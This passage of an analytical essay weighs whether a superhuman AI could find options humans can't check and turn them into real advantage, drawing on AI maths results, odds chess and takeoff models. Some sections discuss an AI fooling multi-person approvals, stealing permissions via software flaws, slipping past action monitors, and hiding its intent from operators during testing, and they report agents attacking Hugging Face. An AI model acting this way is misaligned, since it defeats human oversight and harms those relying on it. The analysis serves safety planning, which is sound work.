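The fixed-budget result also somewhat understates Astra's mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument and still fail to write it in Lean. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), an OpenAI model's disproof of another Erdős conjecture, about distances between points, took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing. The Lean version needed 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove a deep theorem that the 18-page version could cite.

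Progress since then has been fast. People or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release earlier that month.

### How much of the new mathematics people have checked

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts that an unreleased model had produced, covering 372 problems or groups of results. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

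The error rate in OpenAI's 722 manuscripts is unknown, because nobody can review that many in a few days. About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries most about the results without a Lean proof. The independent panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

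A Lean proof leaves very little doubt that an argument is valid, but people still have to check that it proves what they think it does. If someone translates a conjecture into Lean incorrectly, even a valid proof will be of a different statement. Adamczewski and Bloom dealt with this by finalizing the Lean statements in advance and accepting only proofs of exactly those statements.

The accompanying paper can also differ from the Lean proof. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and carries a $1 million prize. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may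 have produced two distinct proofs. If so, the Lean check covers only one of them, and readers would have to check the other themselves.

OpenAI announced more results on 26 October. Their status at the end of that month, as Hindustan Times and UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* describe it, varied a good deal:

| Claim | What OpenAI had released | Who was checking it |
|---|---|---|
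| The Kakeya conjecture, about turning a needle in the smallest possible space, holds in every dimension | The model's output | Any expert who wanted to |
| The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a supposed limit on how fast algorithms can solve certain problems, is false | A written account and a Lean proof | A group that includes two of the people who proposed the hypothesis |
| Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a rigorous mathematical basis | No proof; the 1,147-page argument remained private | Five physicists, who wanted to be convinced before releasing it |

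Many of the papers are also very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found that one of his favourite problems had been solved but couldn't understand the paper. The colleague said that as a journal editor he would have thrown it out. Some of this difficulty may just be bad writing, which better editing would fix. Hector Pasten, of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, thought the papers he looked at were better than others at citing earlier work.

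These papers show that people can sometimes confirm that an option works without seeing why. A valid Lean proof that no mathematician understands is checkable, because a trusted machine can confirm it. Without the machine, the same proof might be opaque. Whether an option is checkable or opaque therefore depends on people's tools as well as their intelligence, and most plans outside mathematics have no equivalent of Lean.

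### An enzyme system that others had studied

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude model had found a new enzyme system in DNA databases "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) compares the system to CRISPR, a bacterial defence that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 Claude agents searched for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and picked 20 for a closer look. One agent noticed a series of short DNA repeats next to two genes in viruses that infect bacteria.

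Scientists already knew of the enzyme, which copies RNA into DNA. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, Anthropic says Claude was apparently the first to recognise other key features of the system, including the repeats and an additional protein. Nobody knows yet what the system does. Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer, called the repeats intriguing and said they deserved further study. Other scientists had not yet reviewed the result when Anthropic announced it.

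Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that his team had been studying the same system for four years. The team hadn't published its findings but had shared some of its research with Claude, The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports. Mestre asked whether Claude had reached the result by its own reasoning or partly from his team's work. According to Cumhuriyet's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemin arkasındaki gerçek! Enzimi yıllardır çalışan biyolog açıkladı*, Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing the system, that Claude doesn't train on users' messages, and that Anthropic's biology team can't see them.

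Outsiders can't easily settle who is right about the source of the idea. But if Mestre's account is accurate, people had found the system themselves. A Stanford team also independently described a comparable but distinct system. Claude's main advantage seems to have been the number of agents it could run. If all 950 agents worked for the full 21 hours, they put in nearly 20,000 hours, about ten years of full-time work for one person. Anthropic estimates that the search would have taken an expert scientist weeks or months.

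OpenAI faces a similar dispute over Navier–Stokes. Alpöge and another mathematician, Tristan Buckmaster, had been working on the problem and alleged that the company had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this. If the allegation is true, the solution is weaker evidence of what the model could have found by itself, although the model may still have finished work that the two mathematicians had not.

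### Persuasion

Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) that AI was more persuasive than debate champions. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

This result fits a 2023 prediction by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that AI would be superhuman at persuasion well before it was superhuman in general intelligence. The experiment used only text, though, which may have kept the canvassers from using part of their skill. They usually talk to people face to face, where they can use their voice and react to expressions. An AI also types faster than a person and can recall relevant facts at once.

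The success rate alone isn't enough to assign this result to a grade. A higher rate might come from techniques that every canvasser knows, used more consistently, in which case the AI's options would be findable. It might also come from wording that experts would have expected to fail, which would be opaque. To distinguish the two, researchers could show experts parts of the conversations without the outcomes and ask them to predict which messages would work. If the experts did no better than chance, the AI would be using something about human psychology that they couldn't recognise.

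### Failures that go unreported

Almost all of these successes were on tasks with a clear test. A Go game has a winner, Lean accepts or rejects a proof, and a donor either gives money or doesn't. The enzyme search is the main exception, and its importance is also the least clear. Developers can train an AI on a clear test, and the AI can use it to discard its own bad ideas. AI's record in these fields may therefore overstate how well it would choose a political strategy or run a company, where the test takes years and there may be only one trial.

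Clear tests also limit which of an AI's ideas people see. Mathematicians accept an AI's proof only if they or a trusted program can confirm it, so every accepted proof is at least checkable. If an AI also produced ideas that nobody could recognise as correct, they wouldn't be counted as successes, so the number of successes in mathematics can't show that such ideas are rare.

The mathematician Terence Tao complains that people announce AI's successes in mathematics but not its failures. Adamczewski and Bloom, who quote him, call the announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". When OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* in August 2026, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that it left out how many other problems the company had tried and failed to solve. For the October release, OpenAI did report that it had posed about 4,000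 problems to the model. It published 372 groups of results, or about one for every eleven problems. That isn't quite a success rate, because OpenAI left out results it judged less significant and one group can cover several questions. Sutherland wants the company to also publish the problems the model couldn't solve.

A reported success may turn out to be an old result. In 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Bloom, whose website lists the problems, replied that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had done a useful literature search, finding solutions that were already in print.

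Successes that have passed a check still count, however many failures went unreported. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) treats AI's contributions to research mathematics as an existence proof, and one valid proof of an important theorem is enough for that. Unreported failures do matter when judging how reliably a system could find a good option when it needed one. At $300 an attempt and a success rate of 3%, Astra needed roughly $10,000 of computing for each Erdős problem it solved, and nobody could have predicted which ones it would solve. A system with that success rate would usually have failed if it had to solve one particular problem.

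### Whether anyone would notice an opaque option

Outside complete searches like the chess tables, these cases contain no clear example of an option that experts studied carefully, rejected and then saw succeed. How much this absence proves depends on how likely people would be to notice such an option if an AI had used one. Let *p* be the chance someone gives beforehand that today's systems have used an opaque option, and *q* the chance that people would have noticed it. Then:

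Chance after seeing none = *p*(1 − *q*) / (*p*(1 − *q*) + 1 − *p*)

Suppose *p* is 50%. If people would notice nine times in ten, seeing no examples lowers the chance to about 9%. If they would notice only one time in ten, it lowers the chance to about 47%.

In games, *q* is fairly high. Millions of people study the programs' moves, every game ends with a result, and players can compare what experts expected with what happened. Few moves like move 37 stay mysterious after long study, which is evidence that people can check most good moves in Go, at least if they can consult a program.

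Elsewhere *q* is probably low. If an AI suggests a plan that looks useless, people will usually ignore it and never learn that it would have worked. If the AI carries out the plan without asking, people see only the success, and by then they may have an explanation that makes the plan look obvious, or they may attribute the success to luck. To find an opaque option, someone has to reject a plan in writing before the result is known and then let it go ahead anyway.

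Researchers could deliberately test AI recommendations that experts reject, in areas where failure does little damage. Suppose an AI recommends 100 leads that biologists would reject, and the biologists give each a 2% chance of working. If the laboratory tested all of them, the biologists would expect about two successes. Thirty successes would mean either that the AI could recognise good leads that the biologists couldn't, or that the biologists were too pessimistic about every kind of lead. To tell which, the researchers would need to mix in rejected leads from human scientists and see whether those also did better than expected. A trial like this could have vindicated Semmelweis, whose advice about washing hands was easy to test and score.

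A trial of today's systems would still be weak evidence about a general system above the human range. AlphaGo was superhuman at one game, and Astra solved a few of the hard problems on a list but failed at most of the others. Neither had better general judgement than people. A system that did would be more likely to find opaque options in domains where nobody can reliably test them.

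## How far better options turn into real advantage

A good plan does little for an agent that can't carry it out. A prisoner may know which key opens his cell, but he can't leave while a guard has it. An AI above human level would also face obstacles in carrying out its plans. It might lack facts, permission to act, or machines that don't exist yet, and it might need to run slow experiments. Its forecasts might also be wrong, and opponents might respond.

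Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, separates thinking from acting with a formula:

Competence = IKC + KC + C

Here I is the agent's intelligence, K is its relevant knowledge, and C is its control, meaning the actions open to it. Each runs from 0 to 1. The first term covers new discoveries, the second known procedures such as recipes, and the third power that requires neither, such as that of a mediocre ruler who inherits an obedient army. An agent with no control has no competence, however intelligent it is.

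The formula assumes that control matters more than intelligence, so it can't be evidence for that claim. No factor exceeds 1, so IKC can't exceed KC, KC can't exceed C, and intelligence never contributes more than a third of the total. Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer, calls the sum an accounting device rather than a calibrated law. An intelligent agent may also be able to increase its control by earning money, persuading people or breaking into computers.

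### Missing facts and slow experiments

Intelligence can't make up for missing facts, as the air conditioner example suggested. Luuk makes the same point with Archimedes, who could never have discovered relativity because he lacked the earlier discoveries it depended on. A new AI could read most of what people have written down, but it would still lack facts that nobody has measured.

Establishing new facts by experiment takes time. Luuk cites an estimate of about 10^33 possible drug-like molecules. Making a promising one takes days or weeks, testing whether it is toxic takes weeks or months, and clinical trials take years. An AI that picked the right molecule on its first guess would save all the time people spend on the wrong ones, but it would still need to test that molecule.

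Luuk argues that reasoning alone can't replace testing. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, for example, but didn't detect it until 2012. That is a fair point about what scientists count as knowledge, but an agent can act on a theory before anyone has confirmed it. The United States never tested a complete uranium bomb before it dropped one on Hiroshima, because the designers were confident it would work. They had already done many smaller experiments on uranium, so they skipped only the last test. An AI could likewise skip clinical trials if it didn't care what happened to patients.

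### Luuk's model of the speed-up

Luuk also models how much faster a more intelligent agent makes discoveries. At each step, an agent picks one hypothesis to test from a pool in which a share *r* is productive. With probability β it picks the best one, and otherwise it guesses at random. Its chance of picking a productive hypothesis is therefore β + (1 − β)*r*. If every test takes equally long, the more intelligent agent is faster by this factor:

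M = [β_high + (1 − β_high)*r*] / [β_low + (1 − β_low)*r*]

The table compares an agent with β = 0.9 and one with β = 0.1.

| Productive share *r* | Tests per success, β = 0.9 | Tests per success, β = 0.1 | Speed-up M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 5.3 | 4.8 |
| 0.01 | 1.11 | 9.2 | 8.3 |
| 0.001 | 1.11 | 9.9 | 8.9 |

The speed-up never exceeds β_high/β_low, which is 9 here, no matter how rare productive hypotheses become. The weaker agent still picks the best hypothesis one time in ten, so it needs at most ten tests per success on average.

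Luuk then simulated agents exploring a set of 100 possible discoveries. The value of each discovery depends on which others the agent has made, and an agent can test some discoveries only after confirming others. He added duds, which are hypotheses that never help, and ran six scenarios 100 times each. In the physical scenarios, a test takes 100 units of time instead of 1.

| Scenario | Time, β = 0.1 | Time, β = 0.9 | Speed-up |
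|---|---|---|---|
| 70% known at the start, no duds | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
| 70% known, three duds per real hypothesis | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 |
| Digital: 10% known, nine duds per real hypothesis | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Digital, with slow approvals | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical: 10% known, nine duds per real hypothesis | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
| Physical, with slow approvals | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

Even a perfect chooser, with β = 1, needed 902 units of time in the physical domain, compared with 9.4 in the digital one. If a unit were a day, the chooser would finish the digital task in about nine days and the physical one in about two and a half years. Nearly all of this gap comes from the longer tests, although Luuk also made the physical discoveries depend on one another more.

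He concludes that a fast takeoff faces a dilemma. Greater intelligence hardly speeds up an easy task, because everyone finishes it soon. It speeds up a hard task much more, but mainly because the weaker agent is so slow. From the first scenario to the second, the better chooser's time rises only from 12 to 13 units, while the weaker agent's more than quadruples. If each test also takes months, the better chooser is still slow, even with a large speed-up.

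### What the model leaves out

In each run, Luuk gives all the agents the same set of hypotheses. They make about the same number of discoveries and reach about the same final level, so intelligence changes only how soon they get there. But people who worry about an AI starting above human intelligence are worried about options that humans would never think of. If a hypothesis is missing from the weaker agent's pool, that agent never tests it, and the speed-up for that discovery has no upper limit. Luuk's bound therefore assumes that weaker agents can find every option, which is the main point in dispute.

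The ceiling of 9 also depends on the values of β that Luuk chose. When he tried a much weaker agent, with β = 0.0009, the ceiling rose to 1,000, but the largest speed-up he saw for that pair was about 82. Nobody knows what β a human researcher has, or whether it falls as problems get harder.

In the model, the agent also gets feedback after every choice, like the lock in the counting example that clicks whenever a dial is right. Suppose instead that a plan works only if five separate choices are all correct, and nothing shows which ones are wrong. With *r* = 0.1, the agent with β = 0.9 gets each choice right 91% of the time and all five right 62% of the time. The agent with β = 0.1 gets each right 19% of the time and all five right about once in 4,000 attempts. The first agent is about 2,500 times as fast, although it is only 4.8 times as likely to get any single choice right. Intelligence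 may therefore give a far larger advantage in long plans whose parts work only together than in Luuk's separate discoveries.

Luuk calls the fixed time per test the model's "strongest structural commitment". His agents can't replace an experiment with a computer simulation, invent a faster instrument or learn about several hypotheses from one test. He replies that a new method needs testing too, but the agent only has to do that once. Suppose a project needs ten tests that take 100 units of time each, and an agent first spends 300 units on a method that cuts each test to one unit. It finishes in 310 units instead of 1,000. With a thousand tests, it finishes in 1,300 units instead of 100,000. Luuk admits that better instruments could make later tests much faster and that his simulation doesn't capture this.

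The comparison also omits an advantage that people have. Each agent runs one test at a time, but humanity has many thousands of laboratories and a new AI might have none. In the physical scenario, the weaker agent takes nine times as long as the better one. Nine laboratories could make up most of that difference if their experiments didn't depend on one another. Luuk warns that extra laboratories can't shorten a single experiment that takes years, which applies to both people and AI.

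### Production and the supply of good ideas

An agent that knows what to build may still have to wait for a factory. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, an essay that argues against a very fast takeoff, points out that new AI chips take months or years to arrive, so a system that improved itself within days would have to use existing chips. The essay also calls nanotechnology, tiny machines that would build things molecule by molecule, mostly a "pipe dream", because living cells already do this about as well as physics allows. Even if that is right, some bacteria double in number in less than an hour, so an agent that could get cells to make what it wanted might not need to wait for a factory.

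In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad raises a different objection, that research gets harder over time, as fishing does once the easy fish are caught. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, but by the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, computer chips kept improving at their usual pace, but the research that went into each improvement grew eighteenfold.

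Thorstad mainly argues against the claim that AI would become vastly more intelligent by repeatedly improving itself. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad thinks such claims need extraordinary evidence, because rapid growth often levels off. He cites a 1960 model that extrapolated world population growth and predicted an infinite population by 2026. Someone who expects a single training run to produce a superhuman system needn't assume such growth. But a system that started above human intelligence would also run out of easy inventions.

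AI may produce a huge burst of progress before diminishing returns slow it down. The chip figures imply that the research needed for each further decade's worth of progress roughly doubles. Suppose AI suddenly provided a thousand times as much research as people do today, and research were the only thing holding progress back. The first decade's worth of progress would take about four days, the next about a week, and the first fifty years' worth less than four months, but the following fifty years' worth would take nearly ten years.

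The gap between AI and people may also widen as ideas get harder to find, which Luuk's formula represents with a smaller *r*. When *r* falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the weaker agent needs 9.2 tests per success instead of 5.3, while the agent that chooses better hardly slows down.

Experts disagree enormously about how all this would work out. Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, an essay on a blog about AI, imagines that by 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. It describes three views of what would follow:

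- *Fast takeoff*: physical technology hardly changes while AI improves itself for some months. Inventions that would have taken people centuries then arrive within months, weeks or days.
- *Slow takeoff*: AI first has to automate the physical industries that supply it, but it still transforms the world within a few years.
- *No takeoff*: research becomes modestly faster, or AI merely keeps it from slowing down.

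Two centuries of progress in six months would be 400 times the normal pace, while the sceptics expect close to the normal pace. These are one writer's sketches of three camps, not survey results. The camps agree on when AI automates science but still differ by a factor of hundreds on the pace of progress, so their disagreement must be mostly about the limits in this section.

### Permissions

In Luuk's scenarios with slow approvals, an agent has to wait for permission to test ten of the discoveries that open the way to most others. In the digital domain, each of these tests takes 20 times as long as an ordinary one. The approvals make the better chooser 4.9 times slower and the weaker agent only 1.6 times slower, because the better chooser wastes few tests and so spends most of its time waiting for approval. It still finishes well ahead, in 51.5 units of time against the weaker agent's 146.

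In the simulation, nobody refuses permission and no agent gets around the rules. In reality, a refusal could stop a plan completely, or an AI might steal the permission it needed. Genewein and colleagues mention AI runs that found nearly a thousand flaws in Linux, a widely used operating system, that give a user more control over a computer than they should have. The AI also drafted fixes, so defenders can benefit too. But a permission that exists only in software is weak protection against a system that can find such flaws before anyone fixes them. Luuk accepts that his argument is weakest where an AI can do everything through computers, such as by moving money at machine speed.

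He recommends physical keys and rules that require several people to approve an important action. An AI that fooled only one of them would get nothing. If it had a 50% chance of fooling each person, and each judged independently, it would fool all five members of a committee only about 3% of the time. But if it tried a hundred such committees at different organisations, it would have about a 96% chance of succeeding with at least one. The rule therefore works much better if organisations warn one another about failed attempts.

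### Systems that nobody can predict

Plans can also fail because events differ from the forecast. The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence argues that growing errors, like those in the pinball example, limit how useful intelligence can be. Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, accepts that such limits exist but doubts that people are close to them.

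His evidence comes from a forecasting contest with questions such as whether Greece would still be in the European Union on a certain date. The contest measured errors with the Brier score, which is 0 for perfect forecasts and 0.5 for someone who always says 50%. After the first year, the best forecasters scored 0.25, about the same as someone who always gave 65% to what actually happened. The others scored 0.37, which corresponds to about 57%. By the end of the second year, the best forecasters had reached 0.07, which corresponds to about 81%. They were also more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead.

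These forecasters mostly had no special knowledge of the subjects. They did well partly because they carefully considered what could cause or prevent each event, and an AI could do this for many more possibilities. Because they were human, their results show how much room there is to improve on ordinary people, but not on the best. They also forecast months ahead rather than decades. Sotala cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who report that experts' long-term political forecasts were no better than those of people who simply read newspapers.

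Kahneman and Klein conclude that people develop real expertise only where there are reliable patterns and they get quick, clear feedback. Weather forecasters develop it, but stockbrokers mostly don't. An AI would face the same limits, since it can't learn a pattern that doesn't exist. It could get much more feedback than any person in some fields, for instance by talking to millions of people, but it couldn't rerun an election to see what would have happened otherwise.

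Limits on prediction are a serious problem for a plan that depends on a long series of guesses, but they matter less for an agent that can change its plan as it goes. A sailor can cross an ocean without a forecast for the whole voyage by adjusting the sails each day. Sotala concludes that the limits set no meaningful upper bound on AI, and that AI might become a dominant actor within days or weeks. His argument shows that these limits don't rule out such a rapid rise, but it gives little reason to expect one.

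### Chess with missing pieces

Opponents are harder to plan for than the weather because they try to make the plan fail. Odds chess, in which one player starts without some of their pieces, shows roughly how far skill can make up for fewer resources against an opponent.

Being far better than people at ordinary chess used to help programs surprisingly little when they gave odds, meaning they started with a handicap. Before 2023, even the best programs couldn't consistently beat players rated above 2000 at odds, according to *Search-contempt* (2025), a paper on chess algorithms. Marcogio9 (2024), in *Fine tuning lc0 network for odds games*, gives the best earlier result in matches against grandmasters as 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses, by Komodo Dragon, which started each game without a knight.

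Special versions of the program Leela Chess Zero changed this by exploiting human mistakes. Ordinary programs assume that the opponent will find the best reply, but a program that starts a rook down should lose to the best replies anyway. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler writes that keeping up the tension matters much more in these games than finding the best move. Leela avoids exchanging pieces even when avoiding the exchange worsens its position. Earlier versions got weaker at odds chess when they looked at too many positions per move, because they began to play like ordinary programs.

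*Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports three matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players. Kaufman, a grandmaster who works on the project, also describes games with Fabiano Caruana and Joel Benjamin in the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025). The other two results are from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

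| Leela's missing piece | Opponent | Opponent's thinking time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Nakamura | About 3 minutes | Leela won 14–2 |
| Knight | Caruana, then world number 2 | About 3 minutes | Leela won 8.5–0.5 |
| Knight | Benjamin, a grandmaster | About an hour | Benjamin won 2, lost 1 and drew 5 |
| Rook | Nakamura | About 3 minutes | Leela won 9.5–4.5 |
| Rook | 17 strong players, average rating 2166 | About 90 minutes | Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 |
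| Queen (the opponent gave up a knight) | Jeffery Xiong, a leading grandmaster | About 3 minutes | Xiong won 20–14 |
| Queen | Nakamura | About 1 minute | Drawn match |

Skill can therefore make up for a large disadvantage, but how large depends on how long the opponent has to think. Kaufman estimates that in long games, Leela would score evenly without a rook against a player rated about 2400, and without a knight against one rated about 2600. The version without a rook performed at 2909 against top grandmasters in fast games, but at only 2321 in the slower games in Jerusalem. This gap of about 600 points is three times the estimated difference between a missing rook and a missing knight. Leela moved quickly in both settings, so nearly all of the extra time went to the humans.

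Leela exploited small mistakes. In Jerusalem, everyone who beat it when it played without a rook had an accuracy score of at least 97%, and some players lost with scores above 90%. A large advantage in resources was enough to win only for people who made almost no serious errors.

People with more pieces also do better when they keep the game simple. Kaufman explains that being behind 9 to 8 is better than being behind 5 to 4, so every even exchange helps the side that is ahead. In a comment on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an online analysis of many games, a near-beginner describes eventually beating Leela when it started without its bishops and knights. Once Leela had only a few pieces left, he could check every threat before he moved. By analogy, people who control more resources than an AI should keep the contest slow and simple, for instance by limiting which systems the AI can reach.

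Records of casual games may overstate Leela's strength. The same analysis suggests that people who start winning often stop playing or choose a harder handicap, and that many copy Leela's fast pace. The Jerusalem event avoided much of this problem by offering prize money for wins and draws.

The comparison with chess is limited in several ways. Leela starts with most of its pieces, whereas a new AI might start with almost no money, machines or authority. A player with only a king can't win, however skilled. But an AI could gain resources as it went along, while a chess player can gain pieces only by promoting pawns. Leela also knows all the rules from the start, but an AI might have to run experiments to learn how parts of the world work.

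It also had a lot of practice. By December 2025, people had played more than a million games against the odds versions, and the developers kept improving them. But an AI that wanted to take control and the people who needed to stop it might each get only one attempt, and the people might not know that the contest had begun.

Chess players also can't ask another program for help. The organisers of the games that Xiong won would not pay the prize to anyone they suspected of doing so. A player who starts a queen ahead and copies the moves of an ordinary chess program would almost certainly win. People facing a dangerous AI might have help from other AI systems, provided that those systems were trustworthy and not too far behind. If the dangerous AI started far above every earlier system, that help would be much weaker.

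## Whether a human-level phase lasting seconds would matter

People can get help from weaker AI systems against a dangerous one only if they have time to build the weaker systems, test them and learn which ones to trust. The human-level phase is the obvious time to do this, so a phase lasting seconds may be hardly better than none, depending on exactly what lasts only seconds.

When Yudkowsky spoke of everyone dying in "3 seconds" in a 2021 discussion with Christiano, he meant how long the killing would take, not how long AI would stay at human level. His point was that growth figures would give no warning of it. The remark is consistent with an AI spending months at human level in a laboratory beforehand.

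### What could last only seconds

An AI system might pass through human level in seconds during training. Nobody outside the company would know, and the engineers would notice only if they tested the system during the run. They could stop the run at any time, or have software pause it when a test score passed a chosen level. The brief human-level phase would itself do little harm unless the developers let the system use the internet or other tools during training.

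A company might also release a human-level system and then, seconds later, a far better one. It would need to have both ready beforehand, so the gap would depend on when it chose to publish them and would be little evidence of how fast AI improves. People could notice the weaker system but couldn't learn much from it before the stronger one arrived. The company could prevent this by delaying the stronger one.

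In practice, developers take much longer than seconds between major systems. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an essay about Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, argues that the company made about half a year's normal progress in two months. Outsiders still have some time to react to a jump like that, unless the company uses the new system internally without telling anyone. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 expert workshop, warns that automated AI research could cause "major strategic surprise", although the experts disagreed about how likely this was. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the access its employees have. Those evaluators could notice a system that the public had never heard of.

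The most worrying case is a running system that improves itself from human level to far above it in seconds. If it thinks 10,000 times as fast as a person, it can do more than five hours' worth of human thinking in the two seconds someone needs to read an alert. People could stop it only with limits they had set up in advance.

Anthropic's monitoring shows what such limits might look like. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 AI agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. An automated monitor checked every action before it took effect, usually within seconds. It blocked about one decision in 47,000, and people reviewed only about 50 high-priority cases a week. If each check took two seconds, an agent could take only five consecutive actions in ten seconds, however fast it thought. But the monitor would also have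 to recognise harmful actions, which is hard if they are part of an opaque plan.

### Studying a saved copy

If the human-level phase is short only because training passes through it quickly, people can still study human-level AI for a long time. Developers regularly save copies of a system as it trains. If a run spends ten seconds at human level and the developers save a copy every hour, the chance that they save one during those ten seconds is only 1 in 360. But they can go back to the last copy from below human level, repeat the training from there and stop within the ten seconds. They could then study the resulting system for months.

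In an Anthropic experiment described in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early copy of Claude Opus 4.8 to behave better. After training on only about 2,400 examples, the copy scored close to the released model on ten kinds of fault, such as deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. The experiment didn't measure other faults.

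Developers can make up for a short human-level phase by saving copies of the system, but only if they keep the copies where the system can't change them. Saving and protecting copies is harder when a running system rewrites itself, because the new version may overwrite the old one.

Someone also has to study the copy, but engineers could spend their time improving the newest system instead, since the weaker one has little commercial value once a stronger version exists. Byrnes thinks superintelligence may well arrive before the developers of a brain-like AI have finished their early tests. In a sample week in July 2026, Anthropic gave about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development to safety. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company considers this a conservative estimate, and that some safety research depends more on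 people than on computing power.

If competitors don't wait too, the months of study will end when one of them builds the stronger system. Byrnes thinks a deliberate slowdown would require excellent secrecy and a group far enough ahead to use its lead for testing. Even then, he expects it to gain months at best. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic similarly argues that one laboratory pausing alone would only change who leads. The company wants laboratories in several countries to be able to slow down together and verify that the others have done so.

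The hardest condition to meet is that the copy must behave as the later system will. Byrnes expects brain-like AI to keep learning after its training, so it might fail to understand something during a test and work it out afterwards. The copy might also behave well for a reason that later disappears. In his discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that can hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators, followed perhaps two hours later by one that can hide everything. The earlier AI does nothing suspicious, to avoid getting caught. People who studied it for a year might conclude it was safe, even though the later AI would act against them.

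### How long each use of the phase takes

People want several things from a human-level phase, and a few seconds would be enough for hardly any of them.

- *Warning*: Software can raise an alarm in seconds, but people need longer to work out what happened. From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says the company found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably done it. It later paused some of its training.
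- *Testing*: A short simulated conversation may take minutes. But if a system learns on the job, people may have to watch it work for months to see what it becomes.
- *Practice at fixing faults*: Each attempt means training the system again and repeating the tests. In the main experiments by Chen and colleagues, one attempt on a small model took about 30 minutes of training, and a full search for a good method took up to two days. On larger models the searches lasted a week.
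- *Help with safety research*: This depends on how fast the AI works and how much of the work requires experiments.
- *Time for institutions*: Governments usually need months or years to write rules and enforce them. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2021 that people could already design a vaccine in a day, and that bureaucracy took up the rest of the time.

A saved copy of the human-level system can provide time for testing and practice. It gives institutions time to respond only if somebody tells them about it and the developers hold back the stronger system in the meantime.

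### Ten seconds of work by a million copies

A phase that is very short for people might be long for the AI. If a million copies of a human-level system each thought 10,000 times as fast as a person, then in ten seconds each copy would do about 28 hours of thinking at human speed, or about 3,200 years across all the copies. These figures are hypothetical and don't describe any current system.

Total work = 10 seconds × 10,000 × 1,000,000 = 10^11 seconds, or about 3,200 person-years

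Consecutive thought = 10 seconds × 10,000 = 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours

The total counts thinking day and night. Measured in ordinary working years of 2,000 hours, it would be almost 14,000.

| Quantity | Amount | Tasks it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Total work | 3,200 person-years | Tasks that split into independent parts, such as checking code or trying many ideas |
| Consecutive thought | 28 hours | Tasks in which each step depends on the last, such as building a new theory |
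| Ordinary time | 10 seconds | Training runs, laboratory experiments and replies from people |

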